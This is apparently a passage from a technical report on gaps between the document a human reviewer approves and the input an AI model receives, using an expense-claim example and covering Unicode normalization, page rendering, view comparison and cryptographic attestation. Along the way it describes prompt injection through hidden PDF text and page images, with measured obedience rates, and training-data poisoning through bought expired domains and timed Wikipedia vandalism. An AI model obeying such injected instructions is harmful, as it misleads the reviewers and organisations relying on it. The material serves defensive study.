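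Many divergences also leave no sign in the model's input. In Li's tests of Office files, documents that contained no instructions misled all eight chat assistants and programming agents. A model can't report a missing stamp if nothing in its input mentions one. A warning from a model is useful, but the absence of a warning doesn't establish that the human view and the model input agree.

### What if reviewers miss visible errors too?

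Human reviewers also miss errors that are visible to them. Connecticut Public's *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning* (2025) reports that a US judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each in 2025 over a filing that cited nonexistent cases. Another lawyer, with 35 years of experience, made the same kind of mistake and told the court that recognising several of the AI tool's genuine citations had given him a false sense of security, according to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'*.

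Such cases weaken the assumption that approval is good evidence even about the version reviewers see, and they lower s in the formula above. In many offices, careful reading may prevent more errors than making the two versions match perfectly.

Adding reviewers helps catch visible errors, but not errors that appear only in the model input. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a visible error, and reviewers make their mistakes independently. The probability that three reviewers all miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. A fake citation is a visible error, and anyone who looks it up can expose it, including the opposing lawyer and the judge. If an error appears only in the model input and leaves no trace on the displayed page, everyone who reviews only that page will miss it.

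Whether reviewers could see the text also affects who is responsible. It is reasonable to blame a lawyer for failing to check a visible citation, but harder to blame a manager for missing text that ordinary viewing software doesn't show, unless the company has provided a way to inspect it.

### Hidden text that helps reviewers

Some organisations hide text for a legitimate purpose. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used hidden text in 2026 to catch referees who broke a promise not to use language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers added a hidden instruction to the PDF of every submitted paper. The instruction told a model to include in its review two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion.

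The conference identified 795 reviews by 506 referees, about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those referees. People checked each flagged review. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even a single review at 1 in 10,000. The method, which Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, mostly catches referees who paste in a model's answer with little editing. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time.

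The scheme works because people and models receive different versions of the paper. A referee who reads the displayed page doesn't see the instruction to include the two phrases, and so has no reason to write them. The referees who were caught had submitted reviews under their own names with the planted phrases visible in the text.

Hidden text can therefore be useful, but it has drawbacks even when the organisers mean well. ICML allowed some referees to use language models to help them understand papers and polish reviews. Their PDFs contained the same hidden instruction, so the models they were allowed to use also received a request that the referees couldn't see.

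The conference NeurIPS used a similar method in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist and one of its referees, sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which made some of the hidden prompts visible. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Auer first rejected a paper because he thought its authors, rather than the conference, had added the prompt. He reversed the decision after finding another prompt in a second paper and reading an online discussion. NeurIPS has told referees who notice the prompts not to penalise individual papers, but other referees may have rejected papers without asking about them.

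Another researcher, Sara Atito, found the prompt in the organisers' version of her own paper. Like the manager, she had approved one version of a document while models could receive another. Lin suggests judging such prompts by who benefits. A genuine trap exposes AI use without helping the author, whereas the instructions in the 18 papers favoured their authors. If a referee's software removed all hidden text, it would delete both an author's request for praise and the conference's trap.

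## Canonicalization: one version for the reviewer and the model

Canonicalization is one way to give the manager and the model the same version of the expense claim, so that the manager's approval covers the model input. Software converts all equivalent versions of an input to a single agreed version, the *canonical form*, which both the manager and the model receive.

### What makes a form canonical

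Let f be the software that produces the canonical form, and let x ~ y mean that inputs x and y are equivalent. For the expense claim, two files could count as equivalent if they contain the same claims in the company's reference view. A canonical form then has to meet three conditions:

1. f(x) = f(y) whenever x ~ y
2. f(f(x)) = f(x)
3. f(x) ~ x

Under condition 1, a PDF with a hidden line from an earlier draft produces the same output as a clean PDF that looks identical. Condition 2 (idempotence) means applying f a second time changes nothing. Condition 3 requires f to keep the content intact, because otherwise software that turned every file into a blank page would qualify.

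Conditions 1 and 3 imply condition 2, because f(x) is equivalent to x and so f gives both the same output. They also ensure that f never gives the same output for two claims with different amounts.

Condition 3 is the hardest to meet in practice. Resizing an image so that the decimal point in 84.50 disappears violates the condition, even if the manager and the model receive the same resized image.

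### Changes after the review

If the manager reviews f(x) and the pipeline then applies another step g, the model receives g(f(x)). The manager's approval covers that input only if g preserves every material claim. Where the review happens in the pipeline therefore matters as much as the quality of f.

Some later steps are harmless because they are idempotent, meaning that repeating them changes nothing further. Suppose the company shrinks the receipt to 2,212 × 1,659 pixels itself, saves it in a lossless format and shows it to the manager. Anthropic's API shrinks only images above its limits, so a current Claude model receives the receipt at the size the manager saw. If the company later switches to an older Claude model with a lower limit, the API shrinks the picture again and the model receives a version the manager did not approve.

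PDFs are riskier. If the company renders the pages for the manager but uploads the original PDF, the provider's software renders them again and adds the text layer, which the manager has not seen. To avoid this, the company would have to upload the rendered pages instead. It also has to check the steps that assemble the prompt, since truncation or a summary can remove a remark the manager relied on.

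### What Unicode normalization does

Unicode has had formal canonical forms for decades, so it is a good test of what canonicalization can achieve. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), part of the standard, distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent text should always look and behave the same, as when é is encoded either as one code point or as a plain e followed by a combining accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers characters that look different, such as a superscript 2 and an ordinary 2.

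The two forms that matter most here are NFC, which unifies only canonically equivalent text, and NFKC, which also unifies compatibility-equivalent text. Both break characters into their parts, put any accents in a fixed order, and then recombine what they can.

| Text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e + combining accent | é, one code point | é, one code point |
| 10² | 10² | 102 |
| 2¼ | 2¼ | 21/4 |
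| Roman numeral IV, one code point | Unchanged | I + V |
| Cyrillic "а" that looks like a Latin "a" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Tag characters | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zero-width non-joiner | Unchanged | Unchanged |

NFKC can change the numbers in an expense claim. If the employee marks a footnote with a superscript, 84.50² becomes 84.502. A car hire of 2¼ days becomes 21/4 days, more than twice as long. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to converting text to capitals, which helps with matching but can lose meaning. Its *Normalization* FAQ recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as user names, especially where security matters.

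NFC is safer, but it solves only a small part of the problem. Normalization affects accents and characters for which the standard lists an equivalent. Tag characters, zero-width joiners, display-order controls and look-alike letters from other alphabets have no listed equivalent, so both forms leave them unchanged, including any hidden message written in them.

The forms nearly meet the three conditions, with some practical exceptions. According to the Unicode Consortium, normalizing text a second time could still change a few unusual strings in versions 3.0 to 4.0.1, until a later correction fixed the problem. Unicode now guarantees that normalized text will stay normalized in future versions, but only for characters that already exist. Text containing an unassigned code point may therefore normalize differently once Unicode assigns it.

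Joining two normalized strings can also produce text that isn't normalized. This happens, for example, when one field ends in a plain e and the next begins with a combining accent. An application that assembles prompts should therefore normalize the finished prompt as well as its parts. Any piece of a normalized string is still normalized, so truncation can remove half of a travel policy and leave normalized text.

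Even NFC normalization can change what a program does. The Unicode Consortium's guidance on source code describes a program with two counters whose names look identical, though one contains é as a single code point and the other contains e plus an accent. The program works if the compiler doesn't normalize the names. If it does, the program reports a total of 0 printed lines and double the correct line count for each document. A programming agent could cause the same fault by saving a normalized copy over the original, so it is safer to normalize a separate copy for reading.

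### Stripping invisible characters

Since normalization leaves invisible characters in place, a company might delete them. This would rarely harm English expense claims, but some writing systems need these characters. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to keep neighbouring letters from joining, and some words are misspelled without it. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the main standard, notes that Iran's national standard calls this character a "pseudo space". Thai, Khmer and Burmese text can use a different zero-width character to mark where a line may break.

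Removing invisible characters can also change emoji. If software strips tag characters, the flags of England, Scotland and Wales all turn into the same plain black flag. This breaks condition 3, because three different inputs now have the same output. Removing zero-width joiners splits combined emoji, such as a family, into separate figures.

Display-order controls can help a reviewer see text accurately. The Unicode Consortium recommends tools that insert direction marks into source code mixing Hebrew and Latin letters, so that the code appears in the right order even in a basic terminal. If a filter deletes these marks, the reviewer may see the code in a misleading order.

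Canonicalization should come before any check that depends on the text. In the phishing emails described earlier, an invisible character inside "funding" could hide the word from a filter, and deleting the character afterward would restore the word. For security reasons, the Unicode Consortium advises against simply deleting noncharacters (code points permanently reserved for internal use) and suggests replacing them with a visible symbol.

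A better rule for tag characters is to allow them only in valid flag emoji and report them everywhere else. They are easy to find because they have their own block of code points and never serve as ordinary text. Joiners need a rule for each script, such as allowing the non-joiner between Persian letters but not between the digits of an amount.

### Giving the model the human view

The pipeline can render each page as an image and send the model only the images, instead of cleaning the text. Hidden text and false character maps then never reach the model. The images include stamps, preserve the rows and columns of tables, and show text with display-order controls in the order the manager sees.

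This works only if the model receives the pictures without any extracted text, since a model given both may still repeat the wrong text, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently did in Liu and Ming's tests. The pipeline must also render every page of a long file, unlike Gemini's web chat, which seemed to fall back to text somewhere before 120 pages. Two programs can draw the same page differently, so the manager should look at the pictures the company sends. If the pictures need to be shrunk, robust scaling reduces the risk that the smaller copy shows something different from the original.

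Rendering doesn't help with photographs because they are already pictures. To render a web page, the company still has to decide how far to scroll and which menus to open.

### Does rendering stop prompt injection?

Rendering can give the reviewer and the model the same content, but visible instructions such as "approve this claim" remain on the page, and the model may still follow them.

Models seem less likely to follow an instruction when it arrives as an image. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions at once, one as text and one in an image. The models followed the text instruction 2 to 300 times as often as the one in the image. When the image contained the only instruction, they nearly always followed it, which shows they could read it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because models learn to follow instructions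 mainly from written examples, while images usually appear in training as material to describe.

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) measured the effect for different kinds of instruction. They inserted a command into each of 191 documents that were paired with questions about their content. The command told the model to append a marker to its answer, to put the answer in a set format with the marker, or to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. Six models received each document both as text and as page images, with a warning that the document was untrusted. The commands were legible in the page images, so the experiment tested injection rather than hidden text.

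| Model | Append: text → image | Format: text → image | Replace: text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% |
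| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0% |

Gemini still carried out about half of the image commands to append or format, far more than any other model. But it obeyed almost none of the image commands to replace, while Qwen obeyed 78% of them. A company that tested only one kind of command could therefore choose the wrong model. Haiku rarely obeyed commands in either format, so rendering made little difference for it.

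Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models had failed to read the commands. On a subset of 90 documents, Gemini correctly copied out 91% of the append commands from the images when asked to, but carried out only 38%. Qwen carried out 42% of the append and format commands when it received OCR transcripts of the pages, compared with 71% for the original text and 1% for the images. Rendering a PDF page and then running OCR on it can therefore close a gap between what the reviewer sees and what the model receives, but lose much of the protection against injection that images provide.

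Better image quality weakened the protection. Raising the font size from 20 to 32, or the page width from 704 to 1,280 pixels, each increased the rate at which Qwen followed replacement commands by more than 25 percentage points. Lower-quality pages were safer, but Qwen answered ordinary questions about them less accurately. A company that enlarges its page images so the model can read a tax number may also make the model more likely to follow a command printed on the page.

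An attacker can try again with different wording, and an employee who submits a claim every week would have many chances to do so. With up to eight commands per document, the gap between text and images on appending shrank from 37 percentage points to 3 for Qwen. The gap also largely closed for Gemini on appending and formatting, but it remained significant for GPT-5-nano throughout.

Zhang and colleagues attacked the method harder, using two automated systems and seven specialists who worked for 144 hours in total. They counted a banking task as compromised if any attack succeeded. Rendering reduced the share of compromised tasks from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. For the two strongest models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the difference was about one task out of 45. Rendering may therefore add little to the protection of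 today's best models.

The effect could also fade with new training methods. When Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on 12,379 harmless instructions presented as images, the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train models to operate computers from screenshots might cause a similar change by accident.

A printed command has to be covered before the model processes the page. Liu and colleagues blocked the rest of Qwen's processing from using the tokens at the command's position. This stopped every append command in text, but with images the success rate fell only from 53% to 47%, because the model's image software had already spread the command to other tokens from the same page.

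### Cost and accuracy of page images

Page images cost more to process than text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a short reply from a customer-service tool took about 60 tokens as text but 700 to 1,350 as an image. The total cost rose by only 26% to 55%, because the instructions and tool descriptions remained text.

The effect on accuracy depends on the task. In Liu and colleagues' study, the models kept 93% to 102% of their text score on ordinary questions. On questions that combined two passages, Qwen kept only 62% and GPT-5-nano 89%, while the other four kept at least 97%. An expense check is this kind of task because the model has to compare a receipt with a policy.

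Long strings of digits are particularly hard for models to copy from images. Zhang and colleagues measured how often models exactly copied words that contained a digit, an @ sign or the start of a web address. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 100% correctly from text and 92.7% from images, with errors such as an extra zero in a bank account number. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% on both. The account number for the employee's reimbursement may have more than 20 characters, far more than an amount like 84.50.

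Performance dropped more on programming tasks because an edit often has to match the existing code exactly. On a test of real software bugs, rendering text as images lowered the success rate from 66% to 57% for Haiku and from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. All three models failed more edits when working from images, but an agent can retry a failed edit.

Page size matters too. When Zhang and colleagues put a long document into one tall image, Haiku's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 90% to 14%, often because the API rejected the image. Splitting the text into square pages of 40 lines raised the rate to 99%, so much of the loss came from poor page design, which a company can avoid.

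### Showing the reviewer the model input

The company can also leave the model input unchanged and show it to the manager. The manager might see the resized receipt, the extracted text of the note, or the note with its invisible characters marked. Trail of Bits recommends this for images that software has to shrink. The approach reveals kinds of divergence that the company didn't anticipate.

The preview has to come from the end of the pipeline. If a different program produces it, the manager sees a third version that may match neither the page nor the model input. A commercial provider would have to return the processed file. If it doesn't, the company can extract the text itself, show it to the manager and send exactly that text to the model.

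A resized receipt is easy to review because it still looks like a receipt, and a reviewer can see at once whether the tax number is blurred. Extracted text is harder to review, particularly if the extraction has separated a table's prices from its items. Reviewers can't interpret the tokens themselves, so a preview has to show text and pixels instead.

Revealing invisible characters can also mislead. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of an Arabic string displayed from left to right in its stored order. It looks like a badly printed "welcome", but in normal display it means "forbidden father". A preview should keep the normal reading order and add visible symbols for the invisible controls. A page of Persian may need many joiners, so the reviewer should be able to choose how much to reveal. A 2023 draft of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* included a section on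 levels for "Show Hidden" modes.

If reading the preview adds one minute per claim, 10,000 claims take an extra 167 hours. A preview of the whole prompt would also include the system prompt and a 60-page policy. Reviewers under time pressure may approve the preview without reading it.

The preview also can't replace the original. If the extracted text has 34.50 and the manager reads nothing else, both the manager and the model end up with an amount the employee never claimed. To catch that mistake, the manager has to compare the two versions, which is tedious work that software can do.

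### Comparing the two views

Software can render the page as an image, read the image with OCR or a model, and compare the result with the extracted text. If it finds a material difference, it stops the claim and shows the manager the two passages side by side. Liu and Ming suggest this kind of consistency check as a longer-term defence for PDFs. ScaleGuard applies the same idea to images.

Before comparing texts, the software has to remove differences that don't matter, such as line breaks and joined letters. NFKC is useful here because the software only needs a temporary copy for matching. But NFKC also turns 10² into 102, so the software has to compare amounts separately, using their original characters.

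The comparison also has to preserve order. Comparing the two character sequences would detect the error on Liu and Ming's test page, which shows ABC but yields CAB. They write that a diff-based check can't detect it because both versions contain the same characters, but that is true only of software that counts characters and ignores their order. However, a strict comparison also flags harmless reordering, such as a page number that moves from the bottom of the page to the top.

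#### Who decides which differences are legitimate?

Whether a difference matters depends on the task, so the company has to set the rules. For expense claims, the finance department could stop any claim where the reviewer's and the model's versions differ in an amount, date, currency, name or account number, or in words such as "not" and "already", and ignore other differences. The same rules would work badly for contract review, where nearly every word might matter.

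The sender shouldn't decide, even indirectly, which differences are acceptable. If the software accepts every difference labeled as alternative text, an employee can put a false total in that field. The label can show why the extra text exists, but the software still has to check whether the text adds a claim.

A language model could judge unusual cases that fixed rules don't cover. But it would have to read the suspicious text, which might contain an instruction to approve the difference. A safer arrangement is to let the model stop additional files but never release a file that the fixed rules have stopped.

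#### False alarms

Every reading error in the comparison looks like a divergence. The best error rate in the FinCriticalED test was one fact in 36. At that rate, roughly 1,300 out of 10,000 claims that each depend on five facts would cause a false alarm. If one claim in 1,000 has a real divergence, the manager would have to go through about 130 alarms to find each one, and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously.

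Clean pages should cause far fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 made no errors on words with digits in Zhang and colleagues' sample of rendered pages, which had crisp, computer-generated text. Li's checker for Office files, which had few false alarms, doesn't use OCR at all. Adding a second reading program also helps. If each program misreads one fact in 36, their errors are independent, and an alarm requires both to disagree with the extracted text, the 1,300 false alarms fall to about 40. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because faint print is hard for both programs to read.

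OCR is also slow, so the company could use a structural scanner like Liu and Ming's to choose which files need the full comparison. Photographed receipts have no text layer to compare, so the software can only check that resizing preserved the important details.

The company could combine methods by sending page images to the model, taking account numbers from the text layer, and stopping the claim if the model reads a different number in the image. This would catch both a false text layer and a misread digit, unless the two errors matched. The company could then store a hash of the approved input to detect later changes.

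The table compares how the methods handle each form of divergence. It assumes that no later step changes the input.

| Form of divergence | Model receives page images only | Reviewer sees the model input | Software compares both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Removes hidden text, but not visible instructions | Reveals the extra text if the reviewer reads all of it | Flags the extra text unless a rule accepts it |
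| Omission | Restores stamps and pictures, but small print may be lost | Easy to miss without the original alongside | Flags missing text that OCR can read, but may miss a signature or faint stamp |
| Substitution | Removes false text layers, but the model may misread digits | Reveals a wrong amount only if the reviewer checks it against the original | Flags the wrong amount, with false alarms from OCR errors |
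| Reordering | Keeps the visible layout | Hard to spot in extracted tables | Flags it only if the comparison preserves order, with more false alarms |

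## Attestation: evidence of what the model received

A company that gives the manager and the model the same page images may have to show that it did so months later, when the employee disputes a rejected claim or an auditor questions a paid one. The stored PDF doesn't show what the model received, so the company needs to make a record at the time of the decision, in a form that an outsider can check.

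Such a record relies on hashes and signatures. A *commitment* is a hash that someone stores or publishes to fix exact content. It exposes later changes but doesn't identify who made it. A digital signature identifies the signer, who computes it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An *attestation* is a signed statement, by a named party or by hardware, about which input a system processed and which software it used. A valid signature shows who made the statement but not whether it is true.

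### Three statements that need separate evidence

The record has to support three statements about the expense claim, and each can be true while another is false.

| Statement | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The employee submitted this file | Hash of the PDF, signed and dated by the server that received it | The file may contain text the manager can't see |
| This input came from that file | Receipt that links the two hashes, signed by whoever ran the conversion | The conversion software may have misread the page |
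| This input entered the model | Hash of the complete model input, computed where the model runs and signed by the provider or by hardware | The model may misread its input |

The evidence for the second statement is a *transformation receipt*. For a conversion from x to y, it could take the form

receipt = Sign(H(x), H(y), H(software), settings, time)

where H is a hash function. One receipt covers one step, so a pipeline with four steps needs four.

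Suppose the company renders both pages of the PDF as images small enough that the provider won't shrink them, and sends the model only those images, the company's instructions and its travel policy. A complete record would have five entries, in which the letters stand for hashes.

| Entry | Hashes in the entry | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A (the PDF) | Company's intake server |
| Rendering | A in, B out (the two page images) | Rendering server |
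| Approval | B, with the amount, the payee and the question | Manager |
| Prompt assembly | B, the instructions and the policy in, C out (the complete prompt) | Company's application |
| Model run | C in, D out (the answer) | Provider or secure hardware |

An auditor checks the signatures and then matches the hashes from entry to entry. If someone swapped the PDF after the approval, the new file's hash wouldn't be A, and no rendering receipt would connect it to B. A hidden line in the PDF's text layer would be in the file with hash A but not in the rendering with hash B, so the record would show that the line never reached the model.

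If the company switched to an older Claude model and the API shrank the images, the model run would no longer start from C. The record would then need another receipt for the resizing, and the manager's approval of B might not cover the smaller images.

If a faulty renderer drew 84.50 as 34.50, every signature would still be valid and every letter would still be in place. But the stored images would show 34.50, so an investigator could trace the error to the rendering step instead of blaming the model. The company can produce the first four entries itself but depends on whoever runs the model for the fifth.

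### The grant-evaluation design

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a record of this kind for public agencies that use a model to help assess research proposals. Applicants and auditors want evidence that the agency applied the declared model and scoring rules to the proposal as submitted. But the agency can't publish the model and rules, because applicants would then tailor their proposals to the model.

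The design uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer whose memory the operating system and the cloud company can't read or change. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the software and data loaded into it. It then signs a report containing this hash, called a measurement, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. In this process, known as remote attestation, an outside verifier compares the measurement with a public list of approved hashes. The verifier also supplies a nonce, a fresh random number that the signed report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

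Before a proposal reaches the TEE, other software prepares it:

1. It hashes the original file.
2. It reads all layers of the file, including metadata, comments and revision history.
3. It reduces the file to a canonical form that contains only the readable text and the section structure.
4. It looks for signs of prompt injection, such as phrases that resemble commands, and removes invisible characters.
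5. It lists anything suspicious in a sanitization report and hashes the canonical text.

The TEE checks the canonical text against the logged hash, adds the agency's instructions and scoring rules, hashes the whole prompt and runs the model. It then signs a packet containing the answer, the measurement, the attestation report, a trusted timestamp, and the hashes of the original file, canonical text, prompt and answer.

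This gives good evidence for the third statement because the TEE hashes the prompt and the measurement covers the software that runs the model, which would normally include the tokenizer. It gives weaker evidence for the second statement because the conversion happens outside the TEE.

If the company used this design for expense claims, a faulty or dishonest conversion program could change 84.50 to 34.50, hash the altered text and log that hash. The text would then match the log when the TEE checked it. Bicakci lists five checks for an outside party: the hardware signature, the measurement, the answer's hash, the original file's hash and the timestamp. All five would pass, because none tests whether the canonical text came from the original file.

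Bicakci answers that an auditor can verify that the conversion was deterministic and followed policy. In practice, the auditor would have to rerun the conversion with the same program. The measurement and the list of approved hashes cover the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the software that runs the model, but not the conversion program. The agency could therefore give the auditor a different version from the one it used.

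Bicakci intends the sanitization report to be part of the evidence, but the formula for the signed packet leaves it out too. After a dispute began, an insider could delete the report's entry about white text on page 3 without invalidating the signature. Adding 64 bytes to the packet, for the hashes of the report and the conversion program, would fix both problems, provided that something trustworthy computes the program's hash.

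Moving the conversion into the TEE would prove which program converted the file, but not that the program read the page correctly. The agency would also have to run a PDF parser, a large and complicated program, next to its confidential model. The canonical form contains only text, so a photographed receipt in an expense claim would be left out, and the record would accurately document an incomplete input.

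*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system in which the parties send encrypted data to a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE decrypts the data and hashes the copy in protected memory, so nobody can swap the input between the check and its use. A further signature links the answer to the input, the instructions and the model.

In the first of three applications, hashing and hardware attestation added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time of models with seven to nine billion parameters. Hashing the model's weights took about a minute, but only once, at startup. These figures don't include the overhead of the TEE itself, which Duddu and He estimated at under 7% from earlier benchmarks. Their tests used plain text, so the system has no PDF conversion to attest. In both designs, users must trust the hardware manufacturer, and neither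 design fully protects against side channels, which leak secrets through details such as timing.

### AEX and receipts for API requests

Most companies use a model through an API and have no control over the provider's hardware. Their requests may also pass through other companies' software. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models and had been used in 187 research papers. The paper proposes AEX, an extension to existing APIs that adds a signed attestation to each response.

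The customer's software first computes a request commitment:

request commitment = SHA-256(label ‖ canonical JSON of the request)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and JSON is the text format most APIs use to exchange data. The JSON has to be canonical because two programs can write the same request with different spacing or field order, which would change the hash. The amounts 84.50 and 84.5 give the same commitment if the request contains them as numbers, but not if it contains them as text.

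Some intermediaries add harmless fields, such as a tracking number, so the customer can commit to the whole request, to everything except certain top-level fields, or only to certain fields. The last option also records which of those fields were absent. If the customer lists the field for tools but leaves it out of the request, an intermediary can't give the model access to tools without causing a mismatch.

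Other changes are deliberate. For example, the company's gateway might add the travel policy to each expense claim before forwarding it. AEX records such changes with a second hash, the effective-request commitment, which covers the request after all accepted changes. Each intermediary signs a receipt containing the commitments from before and after its change. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the original request to the effective one, and every step must follow the customer's original choice of fields.

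Guan built a prototype and ran five scenarios 20 times each. All 100 runs passed verification, which took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds depending on the scenario. The prototype ran on one computer with a simulator in place of a model, so these times show only that the cryptography is fast.

According to Guan, AEX can't prove that the provider used a particular model, or that it added no hidden prompt or retrieved text. A receipt for a change doesn't show that the change was reasonable. If the signer is dishonest, the attestation proves only that the signer made the statement.

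#### Does the request commitment cover resizing and tokenization?

It doesn't, because both normally happen after the provider has accepted the request. If the company includes the receipt photograph in the request, the commitment fixes the photograph's bytes as sent, but if the request contains only a link or a file number, the commitment fixes only that link or number.

OpenAI's change to GPT-5.2's image limits, described earlier, altered the documented image size, but the same request with the same nonce would have had the same commitment before and after. A provider could issue a receipt for the resizing, but AEX receipts link one JSON request to another, and Guan doesn't define a receipt for pixels or tokens.

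Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, go further, although their aim is to check bills. Under their TokenProv system, a provider registers hashes of its model, tokenizer, serving rules and the program that puts messages into canonical form. An audit must then confirm that the registered programs turn the accepted messages into the tokens the provider charged for. The evidence can come from a TEE or a cryptographic proof.

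In tests on five models, TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request while the request was running, and more afterwards. Those runs used ordinary signed receipts. Du and colleagues timed proofs separately, but these covered the accounting and matching request hashes, not tokenization, so the overhead of proving which tokens entered the model is still unknown. The audit also accepted a false history in all 500 trials where the agent software, the intermediary and the provider colluded to keep it consistent.

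Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, rejects signed receipts as evidence against a provider because they come from "the party whose cheating we want to detect". Song instead proposes a mathematical proof that anyone can check without seeing the model's weights or the hidden prompts. The proof design covers request encoding, hidden prompts and tokenization. For images and other media, it fixes the bytes and the version of the preprocessing software. It also tokenizes control markers separately from ordinary text, which would show whether a marker in a log was a special token or text a user had typed.

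One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor. At that rate, proofs for 10,000 expense claims would take 52 days, and a company would only trust a far larger model with that job. Proofs are therefore better suited to occasional audits.

### What you see is what you sign

The approval entry raises an older question about what the manager is signing. A digital signature covers a file's bytes, but the signer sees only what a program displays. *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents* (2012) gives the example of a price quotation that updates itself with the latest exchange rates. The displayed price can change after the customer signs, but the signature stays valid because the bytes haven't changed.

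The usual principle is "what you see is what you sign", and one way to follow it is to convert the document to a fixed image before signing. In the worked record, the manager signs B, the hash of the page images, because a signature on A would also cover text that the manager had never seen.

Another approach is to sign the rules for displaying the data. *A Practical Approach to expressing digitally signed documents* (2019) describes a system for official forms, such as tax declarations, that keeps the data separate from the stylesheet that lays it out on the screen. The form's designer signs the stylesheet, so a taxpayer's software can check that it is displaying the form as intended. A signed stylesheet works much like a transformation receipt, except that the designer signs the conversion rules in advance rather than the result.

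Payment law applies the principle to individual transactions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) summarises the European rules for remote payments. The payer has to see the amount and the payee, the approval code has to be linked to both, and changing either invalidates the code. The manager's approval can work the same way. If it names 84.50 euros and the employee's account, nobody can use it to pay 845 euros or to pay someone else.

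Someone also has to control the program that displays the amount. Kodathala and colleagues compared approval cards written by an AI agent with cards that trusted software generated from the action itself. With a simulated approver, attacks that misdescribed the action succeeded at a rate of 0.54 with the agent's cards and 0.03 with the software's. The study did not test human approvers, and a busy manager may read a card less carefully than the simulated approver did.

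In the user evaluation reported in *Digital Dotted Lines* (2024), participants trusted digital signatures even when they shouldn't have, for example when the signer had used irrelevant personal data. They tended to think tick marks and the word "valid" meant that a document was trustworthy. A green "attested" label on an expense claim could have the same effect, although it would show only that the hashes match. A more useful display would list what each signature covers and show the approved page alongside.

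### Content that changes after the review

Hashes also help when the model itself fetches material that may have changed since a reviewer saw it, such as the restaurant's web page. People who build training collections met this problem early. Many large image collections are only lists of links with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after someone compiled the list.

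Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that some of the linked web addresses had expired and were for sale. Anyone who bought one could replace its pictures, and every later user would download the replacements. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either of two popular collections, a share that earlier work had found sufficient for some attacks. They recommended that list publishers include a SHA-256 hash of each picture so that users can discard any that have changed. Six of the ten collections they studied adopted this.

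Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62% of the available pictures, many of which had probably only been resized or compressed again by their hosts. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a different picture with the same perceptual hash.

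For a web page, an exact hash would fail even more often, since a new advertisement or a changed date would alter it. The company could instead save the page the manager reviewed and send the model that copy. The copy would not show later price rises, so this suits a question about a past dinner better than one about tomorrow's prices. If the page has to be current, the company can commit only to the facts that matter, such as "set menu, 38 euros", and ask the manager again if they change.

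A hash also can't correct a bad version that someone has already saved. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia's public snapshots copied articles in a predictable order. A vandal could edit an article just before it was copied, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even if a moderator removed it from the live site minutes later. They estimated that this could have affected 6.5% of English articles if nothing else had stopped it. A hash of the snapshot would match the vandalised text. They suggested changing the order or holding each snapshot back until moderators have had time to review it.

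### Preprocessing that an auditor can repeat

A transformation receipt is much stronger evidence if an auditor can repeat the step and get the same hash. Tokenization is easy to repeat, but resizing is harder because the libraries described earlier can produce different pixels even when they offer the same method. Any difference in the pixels changes the hash.

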